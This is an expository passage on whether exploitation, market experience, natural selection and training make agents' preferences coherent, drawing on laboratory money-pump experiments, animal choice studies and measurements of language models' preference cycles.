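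The theorem doesn't cover cyclic preferences like the coffee drinker's. Laibson and Yariv's consumers have a complete and transitive ranking at any one moment, and their incoherence comes from changes in that ranking. Still, competition among traders would presumably push the one-cent fee for swapping cups down to the cost of carrying out a swap. The drinker might then go around the cycle indefinitely and lose mostly time.

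### Harm without a Dutch book

A consumer who is safe from money pumps can still make bad trades. Suppose the consumer in Laibson's example starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. In a competitive market, they end up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so no trader has taken anything. But by their preferences on each day, the original amounts were better. On day 1, they want days 2 and 3 to be more equal than they turn out to be. On day 2, they have less to look forward to, and on day 3 they have less to consume. A rule that forbids only sure profits for an outsider doesn't exclude this outcome.

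Competition can also remove an exploiter's profit without helping the victim. Laibson describes banks where some customers don't foresee the fees for extra services. Suppose an account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers run up $90 in unexpected fees. Competing banks will charge $55 to open an account and break even. The unwary pay $145 in total, while those who take the trouble to avoid the fees pay $55.

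A rival that charged a flat $100 and explained the other banks' fees would attract almost nobody, because the customers it educated would do better to stay with their current banks and avoid the fees. The unwary customers are misinformed, which is different from being incoherent, but the example shows how their losses can continue even though no bank profits from them and the money goes to the other customers.

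### Orderly markets with disorderly traders

A market can also work well without coherent traders or any process that selects them. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported an experiment with computer programs that made random bids and offers in an auction. Each buyer program was assigned a value for a unit, and each seller program was assigned a cost. The auction's rules prevented them from trading at a loss, but the programs had no strategy, memory or ability to learn. They still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same kind of market.

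A single trade shows why this is possible. If a unit is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4, a sale at any price between those amounts creates a total gain of $6. A random price affects only how they share it. If the unit is worth only $3 to the buyer, the rule against losses prevents the sale. When Gode and Sunder removed that rule, the random traders did much worse.

The programs had no consistent view of what price to accept, and nobody replaced the unsuccessful ones. An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that its traders are coherent or that selection has occurred. But a rule kept the programs from making losses, which real traders have to avoid on their own.

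The model in Zhang's *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that less rational traders will persist even under selection. It divides traders into a disciplined group and a group that relies on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. Each group grows or shrinks according to how well it does compared with the other. In Zhang's main numerical example, the disciplined group's success is 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4 and the other group's is 1 + 0.6x, where x is the disciplined group's share of the market.

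Disciplined traders, whose share of the market is x, do better when there are more mistakes to profit from, so their success rises with 1 − x. The 0.4 is the cost of being disciplined. The less rational traders benefit from disciplined ones, who make it easier to buy and sell and keep prices closer to true values. The two groups do equally well when x is 0.375. The disciplined share grows when it is below that level and shrinks when it is above it, so the less rational traders settle at 62.5% of the market.

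Zhang suggests that algorithmic and AI-based trading mainly lowers the cost of discipline. If that cost fell to zero in the example, the disciplined share would rise to 62.5%, but undisciplined traders would still survive. To eliminate them, disciplined trading would have to cost at least 0.6 less than undisciplined trading. If each group instead makes conditions worse for the other, the balance point becomes a threshold. Disciplined traders then take over the whole market if their share starts above it, and undisciplined traders do if it starts below.

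Whether undisciplined traders persist in this model depends on the assumption that they gain from the presence of disciplined ones. Zhang finds this plausible but doesn't derive it from a model of how prices form or test it against data on real traders. The assumption would be false in the coin market, because the mistaken trader keeps getting poorer relative to the accurate one, however much wealth the accurate one already has.

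## What happened when people's inconsistent choices were exploited

Market records seldom show what a trader would have chosen under other circumstances, so it is hard to tell whether the trader is losing to a money pump. In a laboratory, experimenters can look for people who give inconsistent answers and then run the pump on them. Most of these experiments rely on preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

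### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One pair of bets appears in many of the experiments. The likely bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the likely bet but name a higher price for the long shot.

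Suppose someone prefers the likely bet to the long shot but prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $5.50. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5.50, take it back in exchange for the likely bet, and then buy the likely bet back for $4. The person then has neither bet and is $1.50 poorer.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported the pattern in 1971. *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research by Braga (2003), reports that 32% of responses showed it when participants played for real money. Another 5% showed the opposite reversal, in which someone chooses the long shot but puts a higher price on the likely bet. If reversals were only careless mistakes, the two kinds should be closer in number. In *An Extended Replication in Las Vegas*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons betting their own money.

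Economists were skeptical of the finding, and Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They suspected that participants had too little reason to think carefully, so they paid one group a flat $7 and let another play or sell its bets for real. Each person named the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the experimenters drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the person sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise they played it. Under these rules, people do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. The usual reversal still made up 29% of responses in the flat-pay group and 26% in the group with real stakes.

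Incentives may matter more than these totals suggest. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that rewards for honest answers made people's choices more consistent with the prices they gave. With such rewards, a model in which people have stable preferences but make random errors fitted the data as well as any model could.

A reversal usually isn't a cycle of preferences, though it looks like one. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Suppose the sum is $4.50, and a person prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $5.50. Judging by those prices, they should take the long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the likely bet. Since they also choose the likely bet over the long shot, this would complete a cycle like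 the coffee drinker's.

Braga reports that only 10% of the 620 reversals suitable for this test were cycles. In 66%, people took the money over either bet, even though they had put a higher price on the long shot. In the rest, people's choices also formed a consistent order, and only their prices conflicted with it. A trader couldn't lead these people in a circle just by offering swaps among the three options, but would also need to hold them to their prices.

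Most reversals are therefore closer to Armendt's divided mind, which values the same thing in two ways, than to cyclic preferences. Tversky and his colleagues suggest that people pricing a bet give too much weight to the amount they could win. Someone who starts from a $16 prize and lowers the price because the odds are poor may not lower it enough.

### Running the money pump

In experiments without a money pump, people lose very little by making this mistake. Suppose someone asks $5.50 for the long shot when it is worth $3.80 to them, and the random offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10. They lose only if the offer falls between $3.80 and $5.50. That happens 17% of the time and costs them 85 cents on average, for an expected loss of about 14 cents. If the experimenter carries out only one of 18 decisions, the expected loss is less than a cent.

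The economist Glenn Harrison estimated in 1994 that inconsistency cost participants about 0.6 cents per decision in experiments like these. Braga objects that the true cost may have been several times higher, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. But a money pump would take the full $1.50 difference between this person's prices, which would give them a much stronger reason to change.

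Even after a clear demonstration of the pump, people may not know which of their answers to change. In an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student faced the same pair of bets, with points in place of cents. He had chosen the likely bet three times, and his latest prices were 400 points for the likely bet and 550 for the long shot. Lichtenstein talked him through a round of the pump. She paid 401 points for the likely bet, one more than his price, so he ended the round 149 points down. He laughed and agreed that his answers didn't fit together. But he felt that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would serve "just to make myself look rational", and he still said he would be happier playing the likely bet.

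Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tested the money pump with real money in 1985. As Braga describes the experiment, participants started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs, and priced all twelve bets, which were worth $1 to $4 on average. The experimenters then took one group through one round of trades for every pair in which a participant had reversed. Another group answered the same questions without the trades. Both groups then repeated the whole procedure.

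| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average price difference in a reversal, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average price difference in a reversal, without the pump | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The number of reversals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pumped group started with more reversals and the two groups finished almost level. The price differences are better evidence, since they shrank by 46% with the pump and 29% without it.

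Unlike the coffee drinker, the participants didn't agree to these trades one by one. They knew from the start that the experimenters could make any trade that fitted their answers, but they didn't know a money pump was coming. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone can hold people to their answers, but not that the participants would have accepted each trade if they had been free to refuse.

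In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu showed 83 participants three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. They put anyone who reversed through a round of losing trades, asked about the same pair again, and repeated this until the person's answers were consistent. By Braga's account, 29 people reversed on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop reversing. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

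Some of this improvement might have come from practice alone, but the third pair suggests otherwise. By then, 40 people had been through the pump at least once, and one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never been through it. The 40 had already shown themselves prone to reversals, so one would have expected them to do worse.

But participants in this experiment never got to play the bets, so they had no reason to say what the bets were worth to them. They could avoid every loss by giving a higher price to whichever bet they had chosen. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to give answers that nobody can exploit, but their preferences may have stayed the same. The people who lost money remained in the experiment and changed their answers, so the change came from learning rather than from the removal of exploitable people.

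### Whether the lesson carries over

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people who have learned to choose consistently from a money pump stay consistent when nobody can exploit them. They found that the consistency carried over to hypothetical choices, including some where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

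This might be a correction, since overpricing the long shot caused most of the reversals in the experiment by Tversky and his colleagues. It might also be general caution. In a 2007 study, Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren found that people who had experienced the pump tended to put lower prices on other unlikely prizes too, even when they didn't have to compare them with another bet. Someone who lowers all such prices could go too far and produce reversals of the opposite kind.

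The 2007 study also found that people learned from hypothetical money pumps, without losing real money. If an explanation can teach people what a loss would, they can become more consistent even in a society where hardly anyone exploits anyone else. But explanations don't always work, as with the student in Lichtenstein's interview.

### Markets without a money pump

In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden doubt that we can learn much about everyday markets from these experiments. They argue that in everyday life people usually meet obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Following such rules doesn't require consistent preferences. A better test of everyday experience is whether people become consistent through ordinary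 buying and selling.

A 1996 experiment suggested that repeated auctions can make people's inconsistencies less systematic. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had groups of five people sell bets at auction. The person who asked the least sold their bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played theirs. Each bet went through five auctions in a row. According to Braga, 75% of the people who chose the likely bet put a higher price on the long shot in the first auction, but only 28% did in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share who put a higher price on the likely bet rose from 8% to 33%. The two reversals were about equally common by the fifth auction, so the remaining inconsistencies could have been random errors.

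Another explanation is what Loomes and his colleagues call shaping. People who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their price toward the last market price, even though that price is no evidence of their own tastes. In Cox and Grether's auctions, the market price was the second-lowest of five bids, so following it would lower most people's prices. The effect would be strongest for the long shot, because people's prices for it vary most. Reversals could then become rarer without anyone discovering what they preferred.

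The same three economists had earlier tried to separate shaping from learning in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003). They studied a different inconsistency there, the tendency to demand more to sell something than one would pay to buy it. The gap shrank as people repeated the auctions, but the economists also found direct evidence that bids moved toward earlier market prices.

A 2001 experiment with coffee mugs by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler supports the same conclusion. In groups of ten, they set the price at the second-highest bid in buying auctions and the second-lowest in selling auctions. Over repeated rounds, buyers offered more and sellers asked for less, so the difference shrank. When the ninth bid set the price instead, buyers offered less and sellers asked for more. If repetition only helped people discover what a mug was worth to them, changing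 the pricing rule shouldn't have reversed the trend.

In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues used the middle price in each group, which removes this bias. They recruited 175 students, who traded in groups of five or seven. The likely bet had an 81% chance of paying £4, and the long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18. Students went through six rounds of buying auctions and six rounds of selling auctions for both bets, then chose between the bets. The experimenters carried out one decision for real, and students earned £7.06 on average.

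Repeated trading nearly eliminated one inconsistency. In the first round, the market price of the long shot averaged £1.65 more when students were selling than when they were buying. By the sixth round, the difference was 20 pence, too small to distinguish from chance.

The total number of preference reversals hardly changed. Measured with students' selling prices, it went from 59 in the first round to 61 in the sixth. The usual kind fell from 49 to 42, while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19. Measured with buying prices, the total rose from 49 to 53.

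Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. Sellers may ask too much out of a habit of bargaining, and they can learn from an auction that this makes them miss good sales. But an auction doesn't show people that their price for the long shot conflicts with a choice they would make elsewhere. People learn this from the money pump because it uses both the price and the choice in a single series of trades.

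Market prices can also preserve some of the influence of an arbitrary starting point. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) gave 204 students a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, worth £3.45 on average. Before trading, students predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of price ranges, which was weighted toward high prices for half of them and toward low prices for the other half. In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 in the groups with the high list and £6.90 in those with the low list. After eight rounds the prices had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, so about three fifths of the difference remained.

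If the students had settled preferences and the market was revealing them, the two sets of groups should have ended up with similar prices. Trading did weaken the effect of the lists, so Isoni and colleagues don't conclude that people have no preferences at all. But a market can make people's prices more alike without making them more accurate. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) put the wider point in the title of their study of repeated auctions, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*.

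### Experienced traders

People with financial training may need less teaching to choose consistently. Peter Bohm's 1994 experiment, which Braga also reviews, offered finance students and bank employees 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. When 32 students bid for real payments, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment did so, and 18% of those who chose the later payment put a higher price on the earlier one.

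The students bid only once, so they could not have learned from earlier losses or copied earlier prices. Their training can't be the whole explanation either, because people with similar training often reversed their preferences when no money was at stake. But the group with real payments was small, and Bohm didn't test people without financial training on the same payments.

In *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* (2003), John List studied people who trade sports cards for a living or as a serious hobby. Loomes and colleagues report that the difference between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders.

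Either learning or the removal of bad traders could produce this result, and comparing veterans with newcomers can't separate the two. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) found considerable evidence that the market is a "catalyst for rationality", which suggests that trading changes the people who do it.

Whichever process is at work, it leaves some inconsistencies in place. In 2002, List found that even professional card dealers could value a larger set of cards below a smaller one. Loomes and colleagues cite this as an inconsistency that survives experience. The dealers had stayed in business anyway, as the selection-first view would predict if the mistake seldom costs them much.

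### The cost outside the laboratory

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, calculates how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers whose purchases are inconsistent. For example, suppose that one week apples cost $2 each and loaves of bread cost $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and four loaves.

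The shopper paid $9 for each basket, but either one would have cost $6 in the other week. Each week, they paid $3 more for the basket they chose than the other would have cost. If their tastes stayed the same, they wasted $6 of the $18 they spent, and a trader who exploited the pattern could have collected that $6.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to records of people's food purchases. They found many inconsistencies, but exploiting most of them would have yielded little money. After allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. Some of the apparent inconsistency may also be harmless, since people's tastes change and they sometimes buy food for guests.

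These are losses a trader could have caused. The actual losses may be even smaller, because a trader would have to discover each shopper's pattern and then offer the right trades, and competition among traders can protect even a shopper who accepts them all. With so little to lose, a shopper also has little reason to spend time becoming more consistent.

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the broader evidence in 2016 and found little sign that people are harmed by violating coherence norms. This doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, because a study can detect harm only if it tracks people's losses as well as their inconsistencies. But it is evidence against the claim that exploitation routinely harms incoherent people. In the experiments that did produce clear losses, the experimenter knew each person's prices and choices and could hold them to both.

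## Whether natural selection favours consistent choice

Wild animals are rarely offered trades, so if inconsistent choices harm them, it is usually by wasting their energy. Suppose a squirrel prefers a hollow tree to a log pile for storing its nuts, the log pile to a stump, and the stump to the hollow tree. It could spend the autumn carrying its nuts from one to the next. A squirrel that leaves its nuts where they are has more energy for raising young. This is the simple case for expecting natural selection to produce consistent choices.

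Many animals choose consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites studies that found transitive choices between pairs of options in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, worms and slime molds. In one study, male flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two at a time, and their choices put all ten strains in a single order.

But this doesn't show that selection favoured consistency itself. An animal that always heads for the stronger smell will choose transitively, because strengths of smell already form an order. The same is true of any animal that compares options on a single scale. Consistency is harder when options differ in two ways, such as how much food they offer and how dangerous it is to reach.

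### When the best choices form a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that intransitive choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can maximize an animal's fitness (its success in leaving offspring). A food that the animal turns down today may still be there tomorrow, and so may insure the animal against a run of bad luck.

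For example, suppose a bird has two days to feed and will starve only if it finds nothing on both days. Berries always provide 2 units of food. Beetles provide 2 units with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and fishing provides 5 units with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Survival is worth as much to the bird's fitness as 20 extra units of food. Only two of the three foods are within reach, and the bird can expect the same two on both days.

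| Foods within reach | Best plan | Average value | Best plan that starts with the other food | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and berries | Fish first, then fish again after a catch or eat berries after a failure | 24.75 | Berries, then fish | 24.5 |
| Berries and beetles | Berries on both days | 24 | Beetles, then berries | 23.6 |
| Beetles and fish | Beetles first, then fish after a success or try beetles again after a failure | 23.12 | Fish first, then fish again after a catch or try beetles after a failure | 22.55 |

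On the first day, the bird should therefore choose fish over berries, berries over beetles, and beetles over fish. Fishing is worth the risk when the bird can fall back on berries. If its only fallback is beetles, which may also fail, it should start with the beetles.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found cycles in a model where the animal maximizes its long-run rate of food gain and the danger of starving plays no part. The result has two premises, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*: the options available now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. While the animal is handling one food, another may disappear or a better one may return.

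The university compares the animal to a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Suppose house A would make a £9,000 profit in one month, B £40,000 in six months, and C £26,000 in three months. Other work earns the developer £5,000 a month. A and B will sell to other buyers immediately if the developer doesn't buy them, but C will stay on the market for another two months.

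If only A and B are for sale, the developer should buy B. It brings in £40,000 over six months, while A and five months of other work would bring in £34,000. If only B and C are for sale, C is better, because C and three months of other work bring in £41,000. But if only A and C are for sale, the developer should buy A first. C will still be for sale a month later, and the two houses and two months of other work bring in £45,000.

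The developer therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If all three houses are for sale, the best choice is A, even though the developer would choose B over A if C were not for sale. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. This condition differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.

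### Counting expectations as part of the option

In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis argues that the choices in the 2014 result only seem to violate transitivity because there are more than three options. "House A with C still to come" is a different option from "house A and then other work". Once we separate them, the developer has a consistent ranking: A followed by C (£45,000), then C (£41,000), B (£40,000), and A followed by other work (£34,000). The bird's choices also form a single ranking if each option includes the food the bird can fall back on.

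Gintis is right about both models, since each animal maximizes one quantity throughout. This also limits what a trader could do to the bird. A trader who let it choose fish and then secretly removed the berries would leave it worse off, but only because the trader knew something the bird didn't.

Giving the same reply about a real animal is riskier, because if we can redescribe an option whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no behavior will ever count as inconsistent. The reply needs evidence that the animal's condition or expectations differed between the choices.

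### Experiments with bees, jays and slime molds

Experiments that seem to show inconsistency are often small. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) describes 15 bees choosing between artificial flowers that varied in depth and in the amount of sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 made choices that a fixed value for each flower could explain.

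A 1997 experiment with gray jays in Algonquin Provincial Park, Ontario, gave a clearer result. Twelve wild jays collected raisins from wire tubes, where going further in presumably made them more vulnerable to predators. They could take one raisin 28 cm into a tube, two raisins at 42 cm, or three at 56 cm. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time, and two over three 82% of the time. If each option had a fixed value, they should have chosen one raisin over three even more often, but they did so only 48% of the time. This pattern could arise if the jays took the safer option unless the other had a lot more food, since two extra raisins may be worth the danger even if one isn't.

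The jays as a group had no clear preference between one raisin and three, so they didn't prefer the options in a strict cycle. They were more like the coffee drinker who is indifferent between some cups, and the simplest money pumps would not work on them.

Other experiments add a decoy, a poor third option that shouldn't affect the choice between the first two. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that a decoy made both species favor whichever of the original options was more like it. The jays also chose that option more often overall than when they had only two options.

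Slime molds, which have no brain, show a similar effect. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime molds chose the better of two foods much more often when a third, even less attractive food was present. Yet slime molds also choose transitively between pairs, so passing one test of consistency doesn't guarantee passing another. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that ant colonies looking for a nest can sometimes avoid being swayed by a less attractive third option.

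The evidence for decoys in bees now looks weaker. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues (2026) let 92 bumblebees feed from a blue and a purple cluster of artificial flowers with equal amounts of sugar water. For 61 of the bees, one cluster also had two yellow flowers containing only water. After six feeding trips, these bees were no more likely to prefer the cluster that had contained the yellow flowers. Armand and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found very little support for decoy effects in bees.

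In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) directly tested whether starlings' condition could explain a decoy effect. They point out that researchers can describe options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them. If one decoy provides more food than another, the animals trained with it will be less hungry when they choose.

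The experimenters gave starlings a choice between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. Without any decoys, the birds favoured the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Six other birds trained with two different decoys, one of which led them to eat more than the other did. These birds tended to favour the large meal more strongly with the decoy that led them to eat less, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The experimenters gave another six birds extra food to make up the difference in how much they ate, and found no effect of the decoy.

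Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect. But in the group without extra food, the difference in preference grew during each session along with the difference in food intake, which is what the hunger explanation predicts. This explanation fits the jays less well, because they were collecting raisins to store, and the experiment varied the order in which they met the three pairs.

Even roundworms, which are very simple animals, can choose in a strict cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred one odor to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The experimenters adjusted the doses until this cycle appeared reliably, so it is weak evidence of how often worms choose this way in soil. But the same species chooses between bacterial foods as if it were maximizing utility.

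These mixed results are what one would expect if selection acts on rules of behavior, and only through how well they work in the situations animals usually meet. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that several rules may do equally well where they evolved, yet some may do very badly in a laboratory. Tanya Latty, who studied the slime molds, gives an example in Nature News. A foraging animal usually has to decide whether to eat what it has found or keep looking, and may handle that decision well without being good at choosing between two foods side by side.

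In such cases, selection produces inconsistency only as a side effect. Martens and Huneman (2017) distinguish these cases from ones in which selection seems to favor inconsistent choices directly. The bird's and the developer's choices are consistent once we describe their options fully, although they look like examples of direct selection for inconsistency.

### Sharing the same luck

The best choice for an organism can also depend on what happens to others of its kind. In 1996, the economist Arthur Robson showed that selection acts differently on risks that everyone shares than on risks that each individual faces separately.

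Suppose every member of a safe type leaves 1.5 offspring a year and then dies. Members of a risky type leave 3 or 0.5 with equal chance, which averages 1.75. If all the risky individuals have the same luck each year, their numbers triple in a good year and halve in a bad one. One year of each multiplies their numbers by 1.5, for a typical growth factor of about 1.22 a year, which is lower than the safe type's 1.5. After twenty years, the safe type has about 3,325 members for each one it started with, while the risky type typically has about 58. The risky type still has about a 13% chance of being ahead at that point, but this chance approaches zero over time.

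If each risky individual's luck is independent of the others', about half of a large population does well every year. The risky type then grows by a factor of 1.75 a year and after twenty years has about 72,600 members for each original one. The risky type now wins, although each individual's odds are the same as before.

No utility function over an individual's own offspring can favor the right type in both cases, because the individual faces the same outcomes with the same probabilities in each. The logarithm of the number of offspring is the right utility when luck is shared, as it was for the bettors who all bet on one coin, while the number itself is right when luck is independent. To know which to use, we have to know how one individual's luck is related to everyone else's.

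This doesn't yet violate any axiom, since we could count "3 or 0.5 offspring with shared luck" as a separate option. But shared luck can also favor choices that violate independence, the axiom for lotteries. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. *To maximize or randomize?* explains that in this kind of model, everyone who makes the same choice in a generation has the same number of offspring.

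Suppose three years in four are dry. A nest in the valley produces three offspring in a dry year and none in a wet one, and a nest on the plateau does the opposite. An individual does better on average by nesting in the valley, with 2.25 offspring against 0.75 on the plateau. But a type that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. If each individual chooses the valley with probability 3/4, the type multiplies by 2.25 in dry years and 0.75 in wet ones, so it typically grows by about 71% a year.

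Selection therefore favors a lottery over both of its possible results. An agent that maximizes the expected utility of its own results would never strictly prefer the lottery to both, because the lottery's expected utility lies between the utilities of nesting in the valley and nesting on the plateau.

The lottery also works only if individuals accept the result. If everyone who drew the plateau drew again, 15 out of 16 would end up in the valley, and typical growth would fall to about 43% a year. Selection here favors something like McClennen's resolute choice.

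### Treating an organism as a rational agent

Biologists often predict how an animal will behave by asking what a rational agent would do in its place if it wanted as many offspring as possible. The philosopher Samir Okasha has studied when this shortcut, called the rational actor heuristic, gives the right answer. The heuristic fails for the nesting animals if the imagined agent cares only about its own offspring.

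Behavior toward relatives is another test of the heuristic. The natural goal to give the agent is then inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely they are related. Okasha and a colleague found that the heuristic works neatly if the fitness effects of each animal's behavior add up, but that the situation is more complex if they don't.

Suppose that by helping a sibling, an animal would have 2 fewer offspring and the sibling would have 3 more. An agent that values each of its sibling's offspring half as much as one of its own would value helping at −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so it wouldn't help. Selection would also disfavour helping. If a gene for helping is rare, about half the siblings of its carriers also have it. A carrier gains 1 offspring overall when its sibling helps too and loses 2 when it doesn't, an average change of −0.5.

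Now suppose that when both siblings help, each gets 2 extra offspring. A carrier gains 3 when its sibling also helps and still loses 2 when its sibling doesn't, so it averages +0.5 and the gene spreads. But an agent that expects its sibling not to help will still calculate −0.5 and refuse. To predict what evolves, we have to imagine an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance its sibling will do whatever it does. As with shared luck, to describe accurately what selection favors, we have to include how individuals are correlated.

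Okasha also argues that we should treat an organism as an agent only if its evolved traits serve a single purpose. Some genes end up in more than half of a male's sperm and can spread even though they reduce his fertility. Genes that suppress them may then evolve. In such an animal, some traits help one gene spread and hinder the rest, and no single goal explains all the animal's traits.

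## Whether training makes AI systems coherent

Training is a form of selection, but it usually involves no trader who profits from an AI system's mistakes. If only exploiters could make agents coherent, there would be no reason to expect most AI systems to be coherent.

Training for accuracy can favor coherence even when nobody exploits the system, because incoherent forecasts are less accurate than they could be. Suppose developers score forecasts by squared error, the square of the difference between the credence and the result, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A system with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whatever the weather. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.50. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem showing that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared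 error, whatever turns out to be true.

The gain here is only 4%, though, while a system that learned to predict the weather could remove nearly all of its error. If the training questions are only about rain, nothing pushes the system's credence in no rain to be consistent with its credence in rain.

### The preferences of language models

Language models first learn by predicting text, and are then usually trained further, in part on people's ratings of their answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 such models were coherent. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and had the models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

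They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each outcome's utility as varying around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

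These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

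The evidence is better for transitivity than for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but their questions allowed only the answers "A" and "B". A model with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would still have had to pick one. To detect the gap, the researchers would have needed to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices changed.

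Combining the two orders can also hide an inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent, although anyone who controls the order can control its choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models respond coherently to economic content but often weight identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions change. Ramsey called it absurd for choices to depend on the form of an offer in this way.

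Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make a more direct criticism in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Suppose a model chooses A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus random noise of the same size for every item, it would choose A over C at least as often as it chose A over B or B over C. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every test, and in every test when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the questions the same. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

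This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues outright. Their formula allows the noise to differ between outcomes. Uneven noise can break the rule without any conflict of preferences, though it can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete. The seven models were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the rate below 1% came from the largest models.

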